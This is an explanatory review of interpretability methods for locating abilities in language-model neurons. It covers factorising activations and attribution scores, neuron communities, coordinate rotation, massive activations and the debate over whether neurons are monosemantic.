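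To look for larger hierarchies, Shafran and colleagues factorised the activations into 400 factors, then factorised the table of those factors into 200, then 100, then 50. In GPT-2 Small, the factors for single weekdays merged into broader ones for parts of the week and finally into one for days in general. Researchers often see the reverse in SAEs, where one feature of a small SAE splits into several in a larger one. Shafran and colleagues argue that this splitting may reflect how the model combines neurons, not just how SAEs learn.

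Shafran and colleagues checked this on 873 sentences about everyday objects and their parts, using two levels with 500 and 200 factors. For each broad "parent" factor, they listed the tokens that its narrower "children" promoted most and measured what share were also among the parent's top 50. The average was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for unrelated factors. They conclude that the hierarchy belongs to the model and is not an artefact of the method, but the evidence is too weak to show this. More than half of the children's tokens are missing from the parent's list. The algorithm also builds parents from the same neurons as their children, so their effects would probably overlap even if the hierarchy were an artefact, and the comparison with unrelated factors can't rule this out.

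### Active together, used together

Factorisation groups neurons whose activations rise and fall together on the chosen inputs, even if the model does not use them together. In the worked example, neuron 2 is always exactly half as active as neuron 1, so every sensible factorisation puts them in one group. Suppose the task metric is the logit difference between two verbs, and its gradient is 0.4 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2. Removing one unit of factor 1 would then lower the metric by about 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0 = 0.8, all of it through neuron 1.

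The choice of text can create such groups. Weekday names are capitalised in English and often appear in sentences about appointments. In a small set of similar sentences, neurons for capital letters or meetings may activate with the weekday neurons consistently enough to join their factor. More varied text helps separate them because it contains capitals without weekdays.

The opposite error is also possible, because a mechanism that runs through several positions and layers will come out as several unrelated factors. To choose "are" after "The keys on the table", for example, the model registers a plural at "keys" and uses that information at "table", usually in a later layer. The neurons that do these two jobs are active on different tokens, so they appear in different columns of the data, and factorising each layer separately could not group neurons from different layers anyway.

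A factor is therefore a hypothesis about a group of neurons, and testing it takes an intervention. If y_orig and y_alt are the factor's strengths on the original and alternative prompts, and z is its column of Z, a researcher can patch the factor by replacing the activations a with

a + (y_alt − y_orig) × z

and measuring the task metric. This changes only the part of each neuron's activation that the factor accounts for. Replacing the neurons' activations completely would be a different experiment, because it would also disturb any other factors that share those neurons. Shafran and colleagues' interventions only amplified groups. They show that the weekday neurons can push the model towards naming a day, but not that the model would fail to name one without them. Nor do they show that other abilities would survive the loss.

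Intervention can also come before the grouping, rather than only testing the groups afterwards. A researcher can factorise a table of attribution scores instead of activations, and neuron 2 would then have a row of zeros.

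## Factorising attribution scores: separating the mechanisms behind one ability

A table of attribution scores has a row for every MLP neuron and a column for every minimal pair. Each entry is the neuron's score on that pair, either at one token position or summed over all positions.

Factorising this table can group neurons differently from factorising activations, because each entry estimates an effect on the task metric. A neuron's weight therefore depends on how it affects the verb rather than on how active it is. All the entries are in the same unit, so neurons from every layer can go into one table. If the researcher sums the scores over positions, a neuron that responds to the plural at "keys" and another that uses it at "table" also appear in the same column. A mechanism that spans several layers and positions can then come out as a single factor.

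Most studies reduce the table to one ranking instead. Han and colleagues, for example, score each neuron at the last token of the prompt and sum the scores over a task's examples. A sum works well if the model handles every example the same way, but Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 has a separate agreement mechanism for verbs right next to their subjects.

Here is an invented table for such a model. The columns show the original prompts, and the alternative prompts have singular subjects.

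| Neuron | "The keys" | "The boys" | "The keys on the table" | "The boys near the car" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| R | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

Neuron P supports the right verb on the short prompts, and neuron Q does so on the long ones. Neuron R supports the right verb on the short prompts but works against it on the long ones, so its scores cancel when summed. Ranked by summed score, P and Q tie for first, and R ties for last with thousands of neurons that do nothing. Yet patching R would change the metric by about 1.5 on every prompt.

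Summing absolute scores fixes the omission by giving R a total of 6, which moves it to the top. A single list still doesn't show that P and Q never matter on the same prompt, but two factors do. The first has weights of (2, 0, 1.5) for P, Q and R and is present only on the short prompts. The second has weights of (0, 2, −1.5) and is present only on the long ones. Together they reproduce the table exactly.

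### Positive and negative scores

Ordinary NMF cannot produce the −1.5 in that second set of weights. The researcher has to change the table or the method, and either change loses something.

| Treatment | R's row becomes | Factors | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set negative scores to zero | (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 1.5) and (0, 2, 0) | R's harm on the long prompts |
| Split each row into a positive and a negative part | (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1.5, 1.5) | (2, 0, 1.5, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1.5) | The link between R's two rows |
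| Take absolute values | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | (2, 0, 1.5) and (0, 2, 1.5) | Whether R helps or harms |
| Square the scores | (2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25) | (4, 0, 2.25) and (0, 4, 2.25) | The same, and most of the influence of small scores |
| Use semi-NMF | unchanged | (2, 0, 1.5) and (0, 2, −1.5) | The guarantee that factors cannot cancel |

Setting negative scores to zero is the riskiest choice for a claim about where an ability is located. It makes R appear to matter only for short prompts and hides the evidence that removing R would improve the model on long ones.

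Splitting the rows loses no information, because subtracting the negative part from the positive part gives back the original score. But the algorithm treats the two parts as unrelated neurons, so it can put both into one factor. That factor would then have R helping and harming on the same prompt, which never happens in the data. *Understanding RL Vision*, which combines attribution with NMF to study a model that plays the video game CoinRun, also separates the signs, showing what the model uses to predict success separately from what it uses to predict failure.

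Absolute values correctly put R in both groups, but a researcher has to go back to the original table to find out what R does in each. Squaring the scores adds a further distortion because NMF minimises squared errors, so a score's influence on the fit grows with its fourth power. A score of 2 then counts 10,000 times as much as a score of 0.2, and the factorisation may leave out a mechanism made up of many small contributions.

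Semi-NMF gives the most natural description of R but, as with activations, it needs a limit on the number of neurons per factor. Without that limit, (2, −1, 2.25) could replace the first factor if the second factor were also present at half strength on the short prompts. Q would then appear to do harm on those prompts, even though its score there is zero.

Sometimes the same group of neurons helps on some prompts and harms on others. Semi-NMF and splitting both need two factors to describe such a group, with the same neurons but opposite effects, because a factor's strength cannot be negative. Taking the absolute values of the scores would give a single factor, which may be preferable for locating the mechanism, but a researcher needs both factors to see when it goes wrong.

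### From minimal pairs to ablation

No published study appears to have applied sparse NMF directly to attribution-patching scores, but researchers have tried most of the steps separately.

1. **Write varied minimal pairs.** For agreement, include sentences with and without words between the subject and verb, and several kinds of intervening phrase. Set aside some pairs of each kind for step 6. If two mechanisms keep the same relative strength on every pair, no factorisation can separate them.
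2. **Build the score table.** Compute the attribution score of every neuron on every pair, and keep the scores separate instead of averaging them. Patch a sample of neurons to check the estimates.
3. **Scale the columns.** Divide each column by its length, so that a few pairs with huge scores don't determine the factors. Leave the rows as they are, because the size of a row shows how much the neuron matters.
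4. **Factorise.** Choose a treatment for negative scores and a limit on the number of neurons per factor. Run the algorithm with several numbers of factors and several random starts, and keep the factors that recur.
5. **Read each factor in both directions.** Look at the pairs on which it is strongest and at the neurons with the largest weights.
6. **Ablate on the pairs set aside.** Compute their scores, hold the factors fixed and solve only for the strengths. Then replace the activations of one factor's neurons with their values from the alternative prompt. The metric should fall where the factor is strong and stay roughly the same elsewhere. Random neurons from the same layers provide a comparison.

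Shared neurons complicate the last step. If the effects are additive, patching P and R together lowers the metric by 3.5 on the short prompts but raises it by 1.5 on the long ones. Removing the factor therefore affects prompts on which its strength is zero, even though the factor itself is correct.

With a factor of activations, the researcher can get around this by removing only the factor's share of each neuron's activation. A factor of scores doesn't allow that, because its weights are effects on the metric, in logits, and don't specify what activation to write in. The researcher has to replace R completely or leave it alone, so the test is worth running both with and without the shared neurons.

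### Factorising the sensitivity of the weights

The closest published method factorises squared gradients, but with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *NPEFF*, start from the Fisher information, which measures how much a model's output probabilities change when its weights change slightly. In its simplest, diagonal form, it gives one number for each weight θ_i on each input x:

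f_i(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) × (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²

The sum runs over the possible answers y and counts each one in proportion to its probability. Squares are never negative, so ordinary NMF can factorise a table of these numbers directly. Each factor is then a set of weights that affect the output on the same inputs.

A fuller version also keeps the products of the gradients for different weights, which form a matrix F(x) for each input. It approximates these matrices with shared vectors g_k:

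F(x_j) ≈ Σ_k Y_kj g_k g_kᵀ, with every strength Y_kj ≥ 0

The products show whether two weights push the output in the same or opposite directions, which the diagonal form leaves out. Since g_k and −g_k give the same product, the products don't show which direction helps.

NPEFF needs no alternative prompt or right answer, so a weight can get a high value even if it is unrelated to the contrast in a minimal pair. Its factors give values to weights rather than neurons, although a researcher could look up which neurons the weights belong to.

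Matena and Raffel applied the fuller version to BERT, an older language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used 50,000 sentence pairs and 512 factors, then fitted the factors' strengths for 50,000 new pairs. Their first attempts produced factors devoted to outliers, so they scaled each input's values to the same overall size. One factor was strongest when the second sentence added a detail that the first did not support, such as changing "a child is looking at an exhibit" to say that the exhibit is "of a monkey". In a model trained to spot duplicate questions, another factor picked out pairs that asked the same thing about different places. Each factor covers one strategy within a task, which a single ranking for the whole task would have mixed with the others.

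Matena and Raffel tested the factors by changing the weights slightly in the direction of one factor and measuring how far the output probabilities moved. For the sentence-inference model, the median factor changed the output 7.6 times as much on its 128 strongest inputs as on randomly chosen ones. With the diagonal form, the ratio was 5.3, and only about half of the factors seemed interpretable. The diagonal form did better on an image classifier with 1,000 categories, where its ratio was 4.8 and the other form's was 2.5. These ratios are slightly inflated because Matena and Raffel moved the weights both forwards and backwards along the direction and reported the larger ratio.

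They also tried the method on a small transformer compiled from a known program, so they could check the factors against the concepts the program used. With 32 factors, 30 had a concept shared by all of their 128 strongest inputs, as did 92 when they used 128 factors. Repairing a model was harder, as disrupting each of the 48 factors associated with wrong answers one at a time raised accuracy by at least 0.5% in only four cases.

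In the 2026 version of their paper, Matena and Raffel add a variant that needs less computation because it uses only the gradient for the answer the model predicts. It gave similar results when there were few possible answers, but when there were many, it found mainly the dominant influences on the predicted answer and missed other factors. A table of attribution scores has a similarly narrow focus, because its metric usually compares only two answers. Matena and Raffel also report that different random starts gave largely similar factors, though the differences grew with the number of factors.

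### Neurons that matter on the same prompts

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, group MLP neurons by their scores on ten million prompts. They use neither NMF nor minimal pairs. For each prompt, they take the token that Llama 3.1 8B considers most likely to come next, ŷ, and score every neuron at the last position:

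score = | h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

Here h is the neuron's activation. This is the absolute value of an attribution score with zero as the alternative activation. They then

1. keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of layers 0 to 29;
2. count how often each pair of neurons appears together in these lists;
3. connect two neurons if they appear together far more often than their separate frequencies would predict;
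4. split the resulting network into groups, called communities, with a standard algorithm (Leiden), at six levels of fineness.

After step 1, the grouping uses only whether a neuron is in the top five, so it ignores the sizes of the scores as well as their signs. Scores computed against a zero baseline also favour neurons that are important on almost every prompt, like neuron C in the earlier example. Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons that appeared in the top-five lists for more than 20% of prompts. They excluded these "always on" neurons from the communities but left them running when they tested whether a community was sufficient.

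One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after the article "an". Shilov and colleagues tested six of its neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14, on 8,000 prompts that end in "an". They used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the change in the output probabilities.

| MLP neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 |
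| All except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 |

The six neurons are therefore necessary. They are also sufficient in a limited sense, because the other 86,000 or so neurons in these layers hardly matter, though the attention heads and the other layers kept working throughout. Removing the six did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in these layers, presumably because the remaining neurons push the model towards words that don't fit after "an".

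Testing neurons one at a time would have missed this group. On 100 prompts, with the other neurons in the six layers already switched off, removing any one of the group's six neurons left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07. Removing the two strongest contributors raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. A community that copies names from earlier in the prompt lacks this redundancy, and removing just one neuron from it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

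The results across all communities are more modest. Shilov and colleagues count a held-out prompt as explained if, in at least one layer, some community of at most 128 neurons is necessary and sufficient and the layer matters for the prediction. They explain 10.3% of prompts this way. The share falls to 8.7% for explanations that cover at least four layers and to 3.3% for at least twelve. They also try many communities and combinations of layers for each prompt, so each has many chances to pass.

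They shuffled neurons between communities to check how much of this coverage was due to chance. In the same experiment, which used one million prompts, they compared ways to choose the top five neurons.

| Neurons chosen by | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Activation × gradient, then shuffled between communities | 2.91% |

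This is the best available evidence for grouping neurons by their effects instead of their activity. Communities based on activation alone did no better than shuffled ones. The comparison slightly favours the shuffled communities, since they still consist of neurons that the gradient helped select. It also tests just one method, which looks at only five neurons per layer, so it doesn't show that factorising all the activations would fail in the same way.

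Almost 90% of prompts remain unexplained. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the model may spread those computations over too many neurons, that the scores may have missed the right neurons, or that the prompts may have contained too few examples of the behaviour. Because the method scores only the last position, it also cannot detect a mechanism that begins earlier in the sentence, such as one that registers the plural at "keys". The communities it does find mostly handle small, frequent tasks. A language model classified 42% of them as completing common phrases such as "each other" and 20% as suppressing a particular word. Only 3% concerned grammar, but these covered 15% of the explained prompts.

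The Leiden algorithm also puts each neuron in only one community at a given resolution. In the invented table, R matters alongside P on the short prompts and alongside Q on the long ones, but the algorithm would have to put R in either P's group or Q's. Factorisation can put R in both, which is a good reason to try it on the same scores.

### What makes two units similar

Three other studies look for groups of neurons or features inside a language model without naming the groups in advance. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups MLP neurons by what drives them and how they affect the output. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by their activations. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) groups the features of sparse autoencoders.

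| Study | Units | Two units belong together if | Negative values | Overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matena and Raffel | Weights | The output is sensitive to both on the same inputs | Squared in the diagonal form | Yes |
| Shilov and colleagues | MLP neurons | Both are in the top five of their layers on the same prompts | Absolute values | Only between levels of fineness |
| Arora and colleagues | MLP neurons | The same words drive them and they affect the same logits | Opposite effects count as no similarity | No |
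| Yu and colleagues | MLP neurons | Both are unusually active on the same texts | Absolute values | No |
| Deng and colleagues | SAE features | Their activations rise and fall together within a prompt | None, since the strengths are never negative | Not within a prompt |

ADAG is the closest of the three to factorising attribution scores. It gives each neuron two profiles on every prompt. One records how much each earlier token contributes to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributes to each of the model's five most likely answers. Arora and colleagues compute these contributions with RelP, the modified backward pass described earlier. Two neurons count as similar only if both profiles match. A clustering algorithm then sorts the neurons into however many groups the researcher chooses.

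Setting negative similarities to zero keeps neurons like Q and R apart on the long prompts, where one helps and the other harms. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the answers. The figure was 14.4% when Arora and colleagues ran k-means on the raw profiles.

They tested the groups on questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the activations of a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made the model answer "Texas" instead, with a probability of 93.4%. It apparently still identified the state but not its capital. Removing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, so this group seems to help identify the state. A single ranking for the whole task would have listed both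 groups together. Removing most of the other groups made little difference, which may mean that they are unimportant or that other neurons compensate for them.

Yu and colleagues jointly divide all the MLP neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into modules and a set of texts into matching groups. Their algorithm searches for modules whose neurons are especially active on the matching texts, and it penalises very small modules. With ten modules in the 7B model, they could predict a text's category from the average activity of each module with 75% accuracy, compared with 61% to 73% for five standard clustering methods. The modules therefore contain information about the kind of text, but this evaluation does not test whether the model needs a "mathematics" module to do mathematics. The separation between modules is also not a finding, because the algorithm requires every neuron to belong to exactly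 one.

Deng and colleagues also start from activity, but then intervene. In Gemma 2 2B, they connect SAE features in neighbouring layers if their activations correlate above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. They drop features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text and treat each connected set as a group. For most prompts, only two or three groups markedly affected the answer when removed.

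Changing those few groups could change the model's answer. On a question about the language of China, removing the China group and amplifying the Nigeria group made the model answer "English", Nigeria's official language. Such swaps between countries succeeded in 96% of attempts, while swaps between verbs in tasks such as forming the past tense succeeded in 48%. Deng and colleagues identified the country groups by removing each one and watching which answers changed. They could not have found the right groups by reading feature descriptions, because none of the descriptions in the groups from prompts about Spain mentioned Spain.

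## Is a single hidden dimension the right unit?

Any list of important hidden dimensions rests on the assumption that individual dimensions are meaningful. If they aren't, a high-scoring dimension may be just an arbitrary part of a mechanism. The assumption is reasonable for MLP neurons but mostly unfounded for residual-stream dimensions.

### Rotating the coordinates

A researcher can rotate the residual stream of a trained transformer without changing the model's outputs. They apply a rotation matrix to everything that writes to the stream, and its inverse wherever the model reads from it. Every block then receives the same input as before, and the logits are the same on every prompt. The rescaling step before each block still works because it depends on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. If that step also multiplies each coordinate by a constant, the researcher can first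 merge those constants into the next matrix. But after such a rotation of Llama 3 8B, each of the stream's 4,096 dimensions is a mixture of the old ones. A claim that one dimension carries the plural could therefore be true before the rotation and false after it, although the model gives identical answers.

The same trick fails inside an MLP block, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Take two neurons with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The inputs (1, −1) give the activations (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45° gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Arora and colleagues call coordinates like these a "privileged basis", meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with single dimensions but doesn't guarantee it.

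A two-dimensional stream shows how rotation affects attribution scores. Suppose the plural is encoded entirely in the first dimension, which has a value of 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative. Suppose also that the metric rises by 1 for each unit increase in that value.

| Coordinates | Difference in activation | Gradient | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 and 0 | 2 |
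| Rotated by 45° | (1.41, 1.41) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 1 | 2 |

The rotation has split one important dimension into two that are each half as important. Because this metric is linear, real activation patching would give the same scores, so better estimates would not help. In 4,096 dimensions, a rotation could spread the representation of the plural evenly, giving each coordinate 1/4,096 of the total score. Rotation can also reverse a ranking. If the gradient were (1, 1) instead, the scores would be 2 and 0 before the rotation and 0 and 2 after it.

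Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients to build circuits for subject-verb agreement, some from MLP neurons and others from MLP output coordinates. An MLP block's output carries the same update as its neurons, but in residual-stream coordinates. At similar faithfulness, the output circuits were about 100 times larger than the neuron circuits, even though each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has far fewer output coordinates than neurons. Results were similar in Gemma 2 2B. The neurons' scores were more spread out, with more extreme values, so a few neurons could account for most of the effect. The highest-scoring output coordinates were also heavily concentrated in the last two layers, while the neurons came from throughout the model, so a researcher who ranked output coordinates would have located agreement in a different place.

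### A few enormous residual-stream dimensions

A few residual-stream dimensions have a special role in trained models. Early MLP blocks write extremely large values into them at certain tokens, often the first one, and these values cause later heads to attend to those tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70 to 99.9% of the residual-stream variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction.

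The effect on attribution scores depends on the alternative value that is subtracted. The large values can be nearly the same whatever the prompt, so subtracting one prompt's value from the other's in a minimal pair can give a score close to zero. If the alternative is zero, a dimension with a value of 1,000 scores 1 even if its gradient is only 0.001, which may be enough to put it at the top of the list.

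Any method that minimises squared error will mostly fit the dominant direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of what lay outside that direction. The features that seemed most important were also less reproducible than random ones. When they retrained the autoencoders on GPT-2 from other random starts, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

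The features that look important differ between runs because many sets of features can rebuild the dominant direction, as long as the rest of what they contain cancels out, and each run finds a different set. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so that feature looks important. These autoencoders limited how many features could be active but not how strongly. Adding an L1 penalty on activation strength raised the share of the top 50 GPT-2 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%.

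Delisle and Tan tested autoencoders rather than factorisation, but factorising residual-stream activations is likely to run into similar trouble. Semi-NMF minimises the same kind of error, and capping the number of weights per factor doesn't limit their size either. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token is enough, as it cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen 2.5 7B the share stays at 99.7%, so the direction itself has to be removed. Delisle and Tan subtracted it before training and added it back to the reconstruction, after which 73 to 99.5% of the top features recurred in the affected models.

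### Neurons with several meanings

MLP neurons have a privileged basis, but for years most researchers thought them a poor unit because a single neuron is often polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and intervening on it affects the model's behaviour for both. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* discusses two studies from 2023. In one, the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In the other, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the study's most generous measure.

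The usual explanation is superposition, where a model represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three concepts. Concept A activates the first neuron, B activates the second, and C activates both. The first neuron is then active for both A and C, so telling them apart requires looking at both neurons. This works as long as A and B seldom occur together, because together they produce the same pattern as C. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for many more directions that are nearly at right angles, so concepts are less easily confused.

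Neurons can also mix features without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a model may have no more features than neurons and still store them along directions that don't line up with the neurons, as in the rotated example above. A rotation would be enough to undo the mixing in that case, whereas undoing superposition requires more directions than there are neurons.

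In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) produced superposition under controlled conditions. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block be active on any token. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons, then used the description to guess which new examples would activate it. Its guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% by chance. Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse neurons. This shows what happens when a block has to fit a known set of features into fewer neurons, but not how far large models do so when they learn from text directly.

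### The case for neurons

By late 2026 several groups had argued that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. Arora and colleagues based their case on the agreement circuits. With integrated gradients, neurons were still somewhat less sparse than SAE features. RelP closed the gap and produced their circuit of about 200 neurons. They suggest that neurons had looked bad in earlier comparisons because those comparisons used the MLP block's output coordinates instead.

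Some single neurons also had a large effect. For most of 50 state-capital questions like the earlier one about Dallas, changing the strength of one neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. These tests are narrow, since they use templated sentences and simple questions.

Transcoders are networks trained to imitate an MLP block using sparse features, which are meant to replace neurons as the unit of analysis. Surprisingly, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many of these features were copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such copies accounted for 58% of feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were also the features that recurred reliably when training started from another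 random seed.

Copies of neurons were rare in early layers. This fits the earlier paper *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which studied seven smaller models and found superposition in early layers and seemingly dedicated neurons in middle layers. Neurons were also bad at detecting very specific patterns. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the right phrase 76% of the time, while the one that most strongly activated the best neuron almost never did.

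The interpretability company Goodfire made the broadest claims. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, the experts. They reported three main results:

- Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.
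- Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. They identified roles by tracing what drives a neuron and how later neurons use its output.
- Short descriptions written by AI agents let a second model tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the descriptions were used to simulate strong activations, they restored 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron.

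Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. Cammarata, who is also at Goodfire, gives rough figures from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% made no sense yet. He warns that the figures depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as a single thing. He thinks many strange combinations have an ordinary history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

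*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

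That figure doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one thing, as the John neuron shows. Nor does it mean that one neuron holds one fact, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, explains much of the disagreement. It lists several criteria for a unit with a single meaning, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role, and argues that a unit can meet one criterion but not another. The causal role matters most for locating an ability, and on that criterion the evidence for neurons is better than their reputation suggested.

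### How the choice of text makes neurons look simple

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied to Goodfire that such results depend on the text used to obtain them. A neuron may look simple on ordinary documents and behave differently on nonsense, on patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, or on prompts designed to get round its safety training. Since researchers want interpretability to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, those are the cases that count. The post proposes these tests without running them.

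Other results partly support the objection. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but clearly less so when the examples were sampled from the full range of activations. Tigges and colleagues' 95% also comes from a comparison with random text, which is much easier to reject than text on a neighbouring subject.

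The way a model sorts its tokens can have a similar effect. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that expert neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked selective mainly because the router sent them similar tokens. Sorting the same tokens with k-means instead made neurons look almost as selective. The post leaves open whether this holds for the model Goodfire tested.

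The 7.8% in Goodfire's pruning result leaves out a shared expert that processes every token and was not pruned. If that expert's neurons are included, the model kept about 18%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

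These numbers are consistent with a circuit of 200 neurons for agreement. The circuit only has to preserve the preference for one verb over another, with the neurons outside it kept at their average activations. The pruned models have to predict every token of ordinary text with the removed neurons set to zero. A small circuit for one narrow metric is therefore weak evidence that a model needs few neurons for everything it does on a token.

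Minimal pairs are an especially narrow choice of text. If a neuron responds to plurals and to chemical names, 300 agreement pairs will show only its response to plurals. General text can also hide what a neuron does on a narrow task. Arora and colleagues found a neuron in layer 28 whose attribution scores on addition problems picked out sums ending in 7 almost perfectly. Its automatic description, based on general text, mentions years such as 2017 and discussions of US presidents. Neither label is wrong, and "ends in 7" may cover both, but a researcher who searched the descriptions for arithmetic would have missed this neuron.

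### Choosing coordinates for scores and factors

Attribution patching works in any coordinates. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of directions w_k, each with a strength y_k, and let g be the gradient with respect to the vector. The score of direction k is

s_k = (y_k,orig − y_k,alt) × (w_k · g)

An MLP neuron is a special case, with its activation as the strength and its output vector as the direction. The same backward pass can therefore score neurons, SAE features or the factors from a factorisation. If the directions rebuild the vector exactly, the scores add up to the same total whichever directions are used. SAEs rebuild it with some error, and that error needs its own score.

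A short list of high scores is evidence for a set of coordinates only if nobody chose the coordinates with the task in mind. For any one minimal pair, a researcher could point the first axis along the difference between the two activation vectors. The whole score would then fall on that coordinate, and the ability would seem to be located in one dimension. Neurons don't have this problem because training fixed them before anyone wrote the prompts.

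Factorisation is less flexible. Ordinary NMF needs a table without negative numbers, and rotation introduces them: at 45°, the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Semi-NMF can absorb a rotation completely if nothing limits the factors' weights, because

A = ZY implies RA = (RZ)Y

Rotating the coordinates changes the weights but not the strengths or the error. Without a limit on the number of weights per factor, though, the factors aren't short lists of dimensions. Adding that limit makes the lists short but ties the result to the coordinates, because rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has two non-zero weights instead of one. The limit makes sense for MLP neurons, but on the residual stream it would usually keep an arbitrary part of a direction and discard the rest. Sparsity in the strengths is unaffected by rotation, so it is the safer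 constraint there, and SAEs use it.

Sparse strengths also help with superposition. In the example of three concepts in two neurons, NMF with two factors fits the data perfectly by representing C as A plus B. With three factors and a limit of one factor per input, C gets its own factor, even though it shares both its neurons with other concepts.

Gated MLP blocks, as in Llama and Gemma, offer a neater way to handle negative activations than setting them to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that a strongly active gated neuron responds to one input direction when its activation is positive and to a roughly perpendicular one when it is negative. They therefore count each neuron as two units. Giving each unit its own row lets ordinary NMF factorise the table without losing any activations. Splitting attribution scores by sign separated a neuron's helpful effects from its harmful ones, but here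 the two halves detect different inputs, so there is less reason to keep them together.

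## Do different abilities use different neurons?

If MLP neurons are a reasonable unit, a researcher can list the most important neurons for two tasks and count how many appear on both lists. Han and colleagues did this for 46 tasks and concluded that language models divide up their abilities much as the human brain does. The lists do differ between kinds of task, but how much depends on their length, and some of the grouping may come from the form of the prompts.

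### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Neuroscientists have found that different networks of brain regions support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people's minds. Han and colleagues assembled tasks for each of these four domains:

- 8 language tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented word;
- 20 formal reasoning tasks, covering arithmetic, logic, and short programs whose output the model has to predict;
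- 9 physical reasoning tasks, such as judging whether an object floats or sinks;
- 9 social reasoning tasks, such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

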